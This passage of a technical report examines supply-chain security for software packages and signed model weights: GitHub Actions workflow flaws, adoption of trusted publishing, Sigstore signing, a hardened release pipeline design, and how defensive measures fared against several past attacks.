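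A project can fix a workflow on its main branch but leave the same flaw on the branches it keeps for older releases. Valsorda found one such compromise, at Kong, where the attacker used an old branch's copy of a workflow that the developers had already patched on the main branch. He says GitHub fixed the underlying problem in November 2025.

Ma and colleagues measured how often workflow flaws remain on release branches after being fixed elsewhere in the project. They ran zizmor on workflow files before and after 1.9 million changes and identified 69,865 security fixes in 24,238 projects. They then checked 474,490 release branches of those projects. The flaw remained on 47.3% of the branches, and on 74% of those that contained the workflow. When developers deliberately carried a fix over to another branch, the median delay was 243 days.

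The result is less alarming by project, since about 70% of the projects had no branch with a leftover flaw. The affected projects had 31 such branches on average. Among branches that still had the workflow, 92% kept their unpinned actions after a fix elsewhere, but only 33% kept an unsafe trigger. These rates cover only projects that had fixed something, so they don't show how common the flaws are across GitHub.

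A weak release workflow on an old branch can still obtain a certificate from Fulcio. The certificate would name the old branch, so the model_signing command would reject the signature if the user expected `main`. npm doesn't check the branch, as the Red Hat attack showed, so it would accept a package published from the old one.

### How many packages use trusted publishing and attestations

Trusted publishing on PyPI has grown quickly. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) reported over 19,000 projects using it in November 2024, and PyPI (2025) reported more than 50,000 about a year later. That is about 7% of the roughly 670,000 packages that Kalu and Davis give as PyPI's size. Its share of uploads is higher because many of the other packages are dormant. More than 20% of the files uploaded in 2025 came through trusted publishing, and 17% of uploads had an attestation.

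The two shares are close because attestations are on by default. But Sigstore reported at the launch in November 2024 that just over 5% of the 360 most-downloaded projects were publishing attestations. On npm, only 6 of the 50 most-downloaded packages had provenance for their latest version in April 2026, and two of those six shared a release pipeline.

Many projects still store an upload token. In the May 2026 scan, about 56,000 repositories used PyPI's standard publishing action, and only about 22% of them, roughly 12,000, had moved to trusted publishing. This is hard to reconcile with PyPI's figure of 50,000, although PyPI counts projects, several of which can share a repository, and some projects publish with other tools. PyPI's figure is the better measure of adoption because it comes from PyPI's own records. The scan is more useful as a reminder of how many upload tokens remain for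 attackers to steal.

All of these figures describe publishers. Nobody appears to have published a count of users who verify attestations or signatures on packages or models. Verification runs on the user's computer and usually leaves no public record, so it would be much harder to measure than signing.

### How many models carry signatures

Nobody appears to have counted the signed model weights on any public hub, or the keyless signatures on them. OpenSSF does not say how many models are signed on NVIDIA's NGC or Google's Kaggle, and NVIDIA's signatures would not count as keyless.

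*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, which covers Hugging Face in 2023, comes closest to a count. It counted signed commits, which are changes to a model's repository that the developer signed with a personal key. Of 2.02 million commits to about 100,000 repositories, roughly 1,240 had a signature, and Hugging Face showed 296 of those as valid. The researchers couldn't tell why the others failed, because Hugging Face didn't publish its users' keys and declined to share them.

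That count predates the model_signing tool and is too old to describe current practice. Hugging Face has also grown greatly since then, to about two million models by August 2025, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). The comparison with other registries is still useful. Publishers signed 97.1% of files on Maven Central, the main registry for Java packages, where signing is compulsory. The share was 2% or less on all three registries where signing was optional. If model signing follows the same pattern, a good tool alone will not make it common.

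#### Signed originals and unsigned copies

Even a complete count of signed models could overstate how many users have a signature to check. People who run models on their own computers often download a quantized copy, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Someone other than the original publisher usually makes this copy, and the original signature doesn't match the new files.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, asked whether a user could close this gap by repeating the conversion and comparing the results. They examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of quantized models on Hugging Face. None recorded everything needed to rebuild its files exactly, partly because the usual file format has no field for details such as the compiler. The researchers still rebuilt seven of eight files exactly from four repositories that disclosed more than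 most, after supplying two settings the publishers had left out.

The person who makes the copy could sign it, but as Liu and Tsai point out, the signature would prove only who made the copy. Someone who plants a backdoor during conversion can also produce a valid signature for the result. The original publisher's signature therefore gives many users of open models no direct protection, whether the publisher signed with a stored key or an account.

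### What practitioners report

Interviews suggest that developers like keyless signing because it spares them from managing long-lived keys, as its designers intended. In *Establishing Provenance Before Coding* (2024), a manager praises Sigstore because "you don't have to worry about long-lasting static SSH keys" or about replacing them. Registry counts support this view. On PyPI and Maven Central, over 99% of the signatures that failed in 2023 did so because of a problem with the public key, such as one that had expired or that nobody could find.

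Identity-based signing has usability drawbacks of its own, according to *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability* (Kalu, Tran and colleagues, 2026). The team collected about 3,900 discussions of problems and requests from the GitHub pages of five signing systems, including Sigstore, between November 2021 and November 2025. Two analysts labelled 180 discussions by hand. The team used 100 of those to develop written instructions for a language model, which labelled the rest, and kept the other 80 to test the model. On those 80, the model was very good at recognising usability problems, but its choice of category matched the analysts' only 62.5% of the time.

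About 76% of the discussions involved a usability problem. The complaints fell into four groups:

| Type of problem | Share of labels |
|---|---|
| Difficulty with setup, log-in or connecting the tool to other systems | 28.1% |
| A missing feature | 27.1% |
| Unclear instructions, errors or other feedback | 26.2% |
| Unexpected behaviour, slowness or security worries | 18.6% |

Some of the complaints concern the checks that would stop an impostor. One reader of Sigstore's documentation found that its verification instructions left out the signer's identity and the provider. A user of another system, Notation, got a general error message when the actual problem was a mismatch in the certificate's identity. People who can't tell a suspicious signature from a mistake in their own settings may learn to ignore both.

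These shares cover more than Sigstore. Almost half of the discussions came from HashiCorp Vault, a system for storing passwords and keys that does much more than signing. The team also left out the model_signing tool. As Kalu and colleagues point out, the 76% is a share of public discussions, not of users. People who never try to verify a signature also don't report trouble verifying one.

Reports about Sigstore's three main components fell by about 4% to 5% a month over the four years. The tools may have become easier to use, but the decline could also reflect changes in how many people use them or where they report problems.

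### Who watches the logs

Interviews have so far provided little evidence on how many publishers check Sigstore's log for certificates they did not request. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) drew on interviews with 17 practitioners about adopting Sigstore, and describes monitors as part of the system. There appears to be no interview study of who runs such monitors, how often they check the log or what they do after an alert.

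The case reports give only a hint: at both TanStack and Ultralytics, outsiders raised the alarm, not anyone watching the signing records.

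## Hardening a model release pipeline, and how each measure has fared

Most advice on securing a release was developed for software packages. A package's release job builds the product from source code, usually in minutes, and other people can repeat the build. Model weights come from a training run that can last weeks, usually on a cluster separate from the CI system. Repeating the run would cost about as much as the original, and the new files would probably differ anyway, because large parallel computations rarely add numbers in exactly the same order. The release pipeline therefore receives finished files that it can't check by rebuilding, and people may use those files for years.

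Weights are easier to protect than software packages in one respect, because a job that signs finished weights doesn't compile anything and so needs few tools and no cache. At Ultralytics and TanStack, the malware got into the release job through cached build dependencies.

### An example pipeline

Suppose that `example-lab`, an invented company, trains a model on its own cluster and signs it with a GitHub workflow. A cautious design could work like this:

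1. When training ends, the cluster hashes every file. It writes the list of hashes to storage where nobody can overwrite an existing entry and the release pipeline can only read.
2. The cluster copies the weights to a separate staging store.
3. An employee starts the release workflow by hand. Tests that need third-party code run in their own jobs, which can't request ID tokens.
4. GitHub holds the signing job until a second person approves it. That person first confirms the fingerprint of the hash list with the training team.
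5. The signing job starts on a fresh runner, restores no cache and calls no third-party action. It hashes the weights, compares the result with the cluster's list and stops if anything differs.
6. The job requests an ID token and signs.
7. The job checks that the list inside the finished signature also matches the cluster's list.
8. Another job, which has the model hub's upload token but can't request ID tokens, publishes the weights and the signature.

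In outline, the signing job looks like this (the script names are invented):

```
permissions: {}

jobs:
  sign:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    environment: model-release
    permissions:
      contents: read
      id-token: write
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@FULL_COMMIT_HASH
      - run: pip install --require-hashes -r signing-tools.txt
      - run: ./fetch_weights_and_record.sh
      - run: python compare_sign_recheck.py
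```

The first line removes every permission from the workflow, and the signing job gets back only the two it needs, so code in the test jobs can't get a certificate. zizmor's *Audit Rules* recommends this pattern because developers often grant a permission to a whole workflow without realising that every job inherits it. Another workflow in the same repository could still request a token, but its certificate would name a different workflow file, and a user who expected the release workflow would reject it.

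Without the comparison in step 5, the signing job would sign whatever it found in the staging store. An intruder who could write to that store would not need to steal a token or tamper with the workflow, because the job would sign the altered files using its own token. The certificate would still show the right workflow, branch and commit. Isolating the job would not prevent this, because isolation protects the means of signing but does not check the files.

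The record of hashes also has to be independent of the files it is used to check. If the cluster stored the hashes next to the weights, an intruder could replace both. Tampered files would also pass the check if a release job computed the "expected" hashes from the files it had just received.

The approver also needs something to check, because a person who sees only a button will probably press it whenever a release is due. GitHub requests approval before the job starts, so the approver can't wait for the result of the comparison. They can instead confirm one fingerprint through another channel, which takes a minute and detects a replaced record.

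Three weaknesses remain. An intruder on the training cluster can alter the weights before the cluster records their hashes. An administrator of the GitHub organisation can switch off the approval rule or rewrite the workflow. The signing job also has to install the signing tool, which brings in third-party code. Sigstore lists eight direct dependencies for version 1.1.1 of model_signing, and a malicious version of any of them would run in the job that holds the ID token. In the example, `--require-hashes` makes Python's installer refuse any file whose hash isn't on a list the company has already reviewed.

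There appears to be no published test of a hardened release pipeline on model weights. The case for hardening is based on attacks against software packages and on how the tools work.

### What the signing tool supports

The model_signing tool has most of the necessary parts, but a publisher has to write the comparison.

| What the pipeline needs | Support in model_signing |
|---|---|
| Hash a model without signing it | Yes, in the Python library; Red Hat's build also has a `digest` command |
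| Sign with the workflow's own identity | Yes, but the setting is off by default |
| Refuse to sign unless the hashes match a given list | No |
| Check the files against a finished signature | Yes, through the normal verification command |

The signing function in Sigstore's *model_signing.signing* takes the location of the model and a location for the signature. It hashes the files it finds, puts the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. It has no argument for the hashes that the publisher expects.

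The library's hashing function returns the same kind of manifest without signing it, so a script can compare the manifest with the cluster's record. The cluster and the signing job must use the same settings. According to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, the tool can hash whole files or pieces of about a gigabyte, and it skips Git's version-control files. If the cluster hashed pieces and the signing job hashed whole files, every comparison would fail, and staff might learn to ignore failures.

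A script that compares the files before signing them leaves a short gap in which they could change, because the signing function hashes them again. Step 7 detects any such change by checking the signed list before publication. Hashing time is proportional to the model's size. At 500 megabytes a second, one pass over a 140-gigabyte model takes just under five minutes, a tiny fraction of the training time.

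Red Hat's *Model Transparency*, the PyPI page for its own build of the tool, also shows that Red Hat did not upload the file through trusted publishing. The upload must have used another credential, and anyone who stole that credential could put malware into other companies' signing jobs. This is another reason to install the tool from a list of reviewed hashes.

Sigstore proposes a simpler arrangement, in which the training workflow gets a certificate and signs the model directly. This removes the gap between training and signing, along with the staging store that an attacker could target. But training code usually depends on many third-party libraries, and any of them could then request a token in the publisher's name. The separate signing job keeps those libraries away from the signing identity, though it leaves a gap that the hash record has to protect.

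### Restricting what outsiders can trigger

Houwing (2026) writes in *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows* that for years GitHub tightened its defaults mainly for new projects, to avoid breaking existing ones. For example, when it made the standard token read-only in February 2023, existing repositories kept the old setting unless they changed it. Several changes in 2026 applied to existing projects too.

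Since June 2026, GitHub has given a job a read-only cache credential if someone other than a collaborator can trigger the event and the job would use the main branch's cache. If such a job tries to save files to the cache, it logs a warning and continues. Jobs triggered by events that need write access to the repository, such as a push, can still read from and write to the cache.

At TanStack, a `pull_request_target` job wrote the poisoned entry to the main branch's cache, which the new rule forbids. trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted* concludes that this exact method no longer works on GitHub's public site. That follows from the published rule, but neither GitHub nor trackr.live reports rerunning the attack to check.

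trackr.live also points out that a trusted workflow can still write to the cache, so an outsider who can influence what it reads may be able to poison the cache indirectly. The announcement doesn't mention GitHub Enterprise Server, which companies run on their own machines. An attacker with a stolen token has another option. The Ultralytics attacker had one that could push code, and a push can still start a workflow that writes to the main cache.

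A release job is safest if it restores no cache. TanStack switched off its release cache immediately after the attack. heise's *After cyberattacks* reports that the project also moved to a restore-only cache step and allowed only core maintainers to change workflows. A restore-only step prevents accidental saves, but a release job that restored a poisoned entry would still run its contents.

In June, GitHub also made the checkout action refuse to fetch code from forks by default, and it has extended this change to older versions of the action. A workflow pinned to a commit from before the change will not get the new default until someone updates the reference. The default would not have stopped the Ultralytics attacker, who put the command in a branch name.

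zizmor's documentation goes further and rejects the common advice that `pull_request_target` is safe as long as the workflow never runs the outsider's code. An outsider can often get code to run indirectly, for instance by influencing the settings that a trusted program reads. If that is right, blocking the event is a better defence than blocking one way of misusing it.

GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) announces that the block will apply to all public repositories, but not private ones, a month later than first planned. GitHub scheduled two trial blocks of two hours each before the deadline so that projects could find out which workflows would stop working. Administrators can allow the `pull_request_target` trigger again for all workflows or only for named ones.

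This block would have stopped the outsiders at Ultralytics, SpotBugs and TanStack if the projects had left it in place. But TanStack's developers might well have allowed the event, since they had chosen it deliberately and knew part of the danger.

### Pinning actions to fixed commits

The tj-actions attack was a large-scale test of pinning, which means using a fixed commit instead of a movable tag. According to The Hacker News' *Hackers Found a Way Around GitHub SHA Pinning* (2026), teams that had pinned the action were unaffected when the attacker moved its tags.

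GitHub lets maintainers make a release immutable, which prevents anyone from moving its tag or replacing its files. In the Trivy attack, this setting protected the one `trivy-action` tag that the attackers could not replace, according to Eclipse Foundation's *Don't become the next Trivy*. The action's maintainer has to turn the setting on, and it protects only releases published afterward. An attacker could still publish a new malicious release and wait for people to adopt it.

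A pin fixes the code but does not show who wrote it. A reference to a well-known action can point to a commit that exists only in a stranger's fork, as happened at reviewdog. The Trivy attackers planted their impostor checkout action this way and labelled it a security fix. The Hacker News reports the same technique against another action, `actions-cool/issues-helper`, in May 2026. An organisation can require its workflows to use pins, but GitHub then checks only that the reference has the form of a full hash, not that the commit belongs to the named project. Some actions also download software when they run, and a pin does not fix that software.

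The Hacker News article advertises a webinar by the security company Chainguard on closing these gaps, and its headline makes pinning sound weaker than it is. The trick can't change a pin that a project has already reviewed, so it works only if somebody accepts a new one. GitHub therefore advises projects to be suspicious of outsiders' pull requests that update pins.

Lockfiles, which became generally available on 28 October (GitHub, 2026), deal with part of the problem. A lockfile records the exact commit of every action and reusable workflow that a workflow depends on, including actions called by other actions, and GitHub runs those commits even if a tag moves (GitHub, 2026). The Hacker News adds that each recorded commit must exist on a branch of the action's own repository, which rules out commits that exist only in a fork. That rule would have excluded the commit used against reviewdog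 but not the tj-actions commit, which the project had merged automatically. Users with a lockfile that predated that commit would still have kept running the older code.

GitHub warns that a lockfile does not show whether an action is safe. Projects also have to adopt lockfiles one workflow at a time, unless an administrator requires them. No public case yet shows how lockfiles perform in an attack.

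Pins and locks go out of date, so a project needs a way to update them. The software company CopilotKit reviewed its 20 repositories after the TanStack attack and found no automatic updates for actions, according to its *TanStack Supply Chain Attack and How to Lock Down GitHub Actions*. The example signing job has less to maintain because it calls only GitHub's checkout action.

### Protected environments and staged publishing

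GitHub keeps the rules of a protected environment in the project's settings, so someone who can only change files can't remove them. This would have mattered at Ultralytics, where the rule about who could publish was in the workflow file and someone using the bot account deleted it. At Red Hat, an environment restricted to the main branch could have blocked the attack if npm had also required that environment.

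Only one of the documented attacks tested approval by a second person, and the approval didn't stop it. At LiteLLM in October 2026, the attacker approved the release with a second stolen identity and could have removed the approval requirement anyway. Approval therefore protects against one stolen account, but not against someone who controls the organisation. It also depends on whether the approver can see anything wrong. At Ultralytics, Jocher himself started the malicious release 8.3.42, and an approver at TanStack would have seen two genuine fixes.

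npm added a different kind of approval in May 2026. With staged publishing, a workflow can upload a new version, but npm does not release it until a maintainer approves it with a second factor. The workflow never has a credential that can publish on its own. A commenter quoted by InfoQ explains that an attacker would have to compromise both the workflow and the maintainer's log-in. The Red Hat attacker controlled a GitHub account, which would not by itself have been enough. The TanStack attacker would have had to hope that a maintainer approved the unexpected versions. Both conclusions are inferences, because staged publishing was not in use in either case.

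Staged publishing is optional. According to InfoQ, GitHub has introduced the moderate protections automatically, but each project must opt in to the strongest ones. A model publisher can get a similar effect by uploading weights to a private repository on the hub and having a second person check the files against the cluster's record before making them public. This person should use an account that the release workflow can't control.

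### Shared workflows and SLSA Level 3

A company with many models can put the signing job in a reusable workflow that every model repository calls. This is the usual way to reach SLSA Build Level 3 on GitHub, because it keeps the caller's code away from the token.

Putting the hash comparison inside the shared workflow also lets users treat the expected identity as evidence that the comparison took place. The certificate names the shared workflow's file, so a repository that skipped the comparison and signed by itself would get a different identity. This holds only if outsiders can't call the workflow or the verifier also checks the source repository. Anyone who can change the shared file can sign every model, so that file needs stricter review than the repositories that use it.

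The evidence for SLSA Level 3 comes mostly from reasoning rather than from real attacks. SLSA's argument that its isolation rules forbid the attack route used against TanStack is convincing, but no public report describes an attacker trying that route against a Level 3 builder and failing.

### Scanners

zizmor can warn about dangerous triggers, release jobs that restore a cache, and permissions that cover a whole workflow. GitHub's own scanner, CodeQL, looks for similar problems. During its trial period, it found more than 800,000 potential vulnerabilities in over 158,000 repositories, according to GitHub (2025). This is a count of warnings, so it doesn't show how many of them an attacker could have exploited.

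trackr.live says that one of CodeQL's rules is meant for the pattern behind the TanStack attack, a workflow that fetches an outsider's code and then saves to the main cache. Nobody seems to have run the rule on TanStack's old workflow to find out. TanStack claims only that a scanner might have caught the problem, and it began using zizmor afterwards.

A scanner is most useful if it runs on every change. Such a scan could have caught the flaw that Ultralytics fixed and then reintroduced, if its rules covered the pattern. It would not have helped Red Hat, where GitHub ran the attacker's new workflow file as soon as it arrived. None of CopilotKit's 20 repositories had a workflow scanner.

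### Removing old tokens

Deleting a forgotten token takes the least effort of these measures and has some of the clearest evidence behind it. It would have stopped the last two malicious Ultralytics releases. Aqua Security and LiteLLM both suffered later attacks through credentials they had missed or marked for revocation.

PyPI advises projects to replace every long-lived secret after a break-in, since the attacker has probably copied them all. The difficult part is finding every secret. In June 2026, GitHub introduced a tool that lets companies revoke all of a user's GitHub credentials at once, but it can't revoke tokens for PyPI or a model hub.

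Once a project has moved entirely to trusted publishing, any release without it becomes suspicious, and GitHub reports that researchers already investigate such releases. The equivalent for weights would be an unsigned version of a model whose earlier versions all had signatures. A user would notice the missing signature only if their software had a record that the model should be signed.

### What a log monitor sees

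Some attacks will get past these measures, so the publisher also needs to detect signatures it didn't intend. Sigstore advises model signers to watch the log for entries under their own identity, and has been developing a monitor that runs on GitHub Actions. The certificate log shows that someone obtained a certificate in the publisher's name, and Rekor shows that someone signed with one, along with a hash derived from what they signed.

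A monitor that looks only for unfamiliar identities will miss a malicious signature from the expected workflow. What gives the intruder away depends on how they signed:

| How the intruder signed | Identity in the certificate | Branch, commit and run | What could raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a stolen personal account | As expected | None | A signature that matches no planned release |
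| From a temporary branch, as at Red Hat | Names the wrong branch | An unreviewed commit | The identity |
| With an extra token inside the real signing job | As expected | As expected | Two certificates from one run |
| By altering the weights before the real job signed them | As expected | As expected | Only the hash |
| By altering the weights on the cluster before it recorded the hashes | As expected | As expected | Nothing in the log |

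These outcomes follow from the fields that Fulcio and Rekor record, and nobody appears to have tested a monitor against them. A monitor that checks only names and dates would miss the last two cases.

To detect the fourth, the publisher can check the signatures it meant to release against the cluster's record, then give their hashes to the monitor. The monitor should raise an alarm for any other hash under the publisher's identity. It needs its own copy of the list, because an intruder who controls the release pipeline could add an entry to a list stored there. It should also run outside the GitHub organisation it watches. At LiteLLM, an attacker with the owner's token could have switched off a monitor inside the organisation.

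The signature will continue to verify after an alarm, so the publisher still has to remove the files from the hub and warn everyone who may have downloaded them.

### Alerts from failed runs and from the runner

After the TanStack attack, SLSA suggested an alert for packages published by failed runs. The equivalent in the example pipeline is an alert for any certificate issued to a run whose hash comparison failed. The job should stop after a failed comparison, before it requests a token, so even one such certificate means something else in the job requested it. An intruder who makes no mistakes won't trigger either alert.

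According to trackr.live, GitHub's audit log records some deletions of cache entries but not their creation, and the list of cache entries doesn't show who made each one. So after a poisoning attack, investigators have to compare the time of each entry with the times of workflow runs.

Monitoring software on the runner can detect more. Harden-Runner, from the security company StepSecurity, records network connections, file changes and program activity. It could have detected the TanStack malware sending stolen data to a messaging service. GitHub is testing a network firewall that currently only logs outgoing traffic. Neither would easily detect misuse of a signing identity, because an intruder sends requests to the same services as the publisher, GitHub's token service and Fulcio. An unexpected program making those requests would be a better sign of misuse than their destination.

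### Waiting before adoption

Since July 2026, Dependabot, GitHub's dependency update tool, has waited until a release is three days old before proposing it. zizmor recommends seven days, as does the Eclipse Foundation's *Stop trusting mutable references*, which calls the delay "a time buffer, not a guarantee".

The case reports support even the shorter wait. The malicious versions from Ultralytics, tj-actions, Trivy, LiteLLM and Microsoft's `agent-framework` were all gone within about 18 hours. The first malicious version of the ctx package, however, remained available for ten days. These figures cover only discovered attacks, so they make waiting look more effective than it is. They also show only when the malware disappeared, not how users who waited fared.

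Dependabot doesn't delay security fixes. That is sensible in general, but at Ultralytics the version released as the fix was malicious too.

InfoQ describes complaints that waiting is a crude answer to a technical problem. One commenter replied that a delay doesn't depend on anyone updating malware-detection rules, and gives scanners time to work. That argument is strong for packages, whose malware often starts stealing data or mining cryptocurrency immediately. Backdoored weights might behave normally for months, so a three-day wait would reveal little about the model. It would mainly give the publisher time to check the logs and warn users.

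### Independent rebuilding

For packages, rebuilding is one of the few checks that still work after an intruder has taken over the release job. According to SLSA, users can also install the rebuilt version directly, which protects them from a poisoned cache in the original pipeline even if nobody compares the two builds.

Other people can repeat some of the steps that follow training, such as converting weights to another file format or reducing their precision (quantization), which take far less computing power than training. Given the right settings, Liu and Tsai rebuilt exact copies of seven of eight quantized files. A publisher could release those settings with every converted copy so that users could trace it back to the signed original. Users would still depend on the cluster's record to check the original.

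### The measures against four incidents

The table applies the measures to four attacks on packages and shared actions. "Blocks" means the attack as carried out would have failed, "limits" that it would have reached fewer releases or users, and "reveals" that someone could have noticed the flaw or the attack. "Observed" marks effects seen in the incident. The other entries are inferences from how the measure works, and assume the project had turned it on. The table omits the comparison with a training cluster's record because none of these attacks involved weights.

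| Measure | Ultralytics | tj-actions | TanStack | Red Hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only cache for untrusted triggers | Limits; the attacker also had a token that could push code | No effect | Blocks | No effect |
| Block on `pull_request_target` | Blocks | Blocks the first theft, at SpotBugs | Blocks | No effect |
| Pinned actions or lockfiles | No effect | Blocked it for users who had pinned (observed) | No effect | No effect |
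| Protected environment with approval, main branch only | Limits; could stop 8.3.41 | No effect | Probably no effect | Blocks, if npm also requires the environment |
| Isolated builder at SLSA Level 3 | Limits; stops the first two releases | No effect | Blocks | No effect |
| Workflow scanner | May reveal the flaw beforehand | May reveal the flaw at SpotBugs beforehand | May reveal the flaw beforehand | No effect |
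| Removal of old tokens | Limits; stops the last two releases | No effect; the stolen tokens were in use | No effect | No effect |
| Staged publishing | Limits, if PyPI had an equivalent | No effect | Blocks, unless a maintainer approves | Blocks, unless a maintainer approves |
| Sigstore log records | Revealed the route of the first two releases afterwards (observed) | No effect | Reveals an unplanned burst of releases | Reveals the strange branch |
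| Alert on releases from failed runs | No effect | No effect | Reveals | Unknown |
| Three-day wait by users | Limits | No effect for users of a movable tag | Probably limits | Probably limits |
| Rebuild, or comparison with the source | Revealed a mismatch (observed) | No effect | Reveals, if the build is reproducible | Reveals, if the rebuild uses the main branch |
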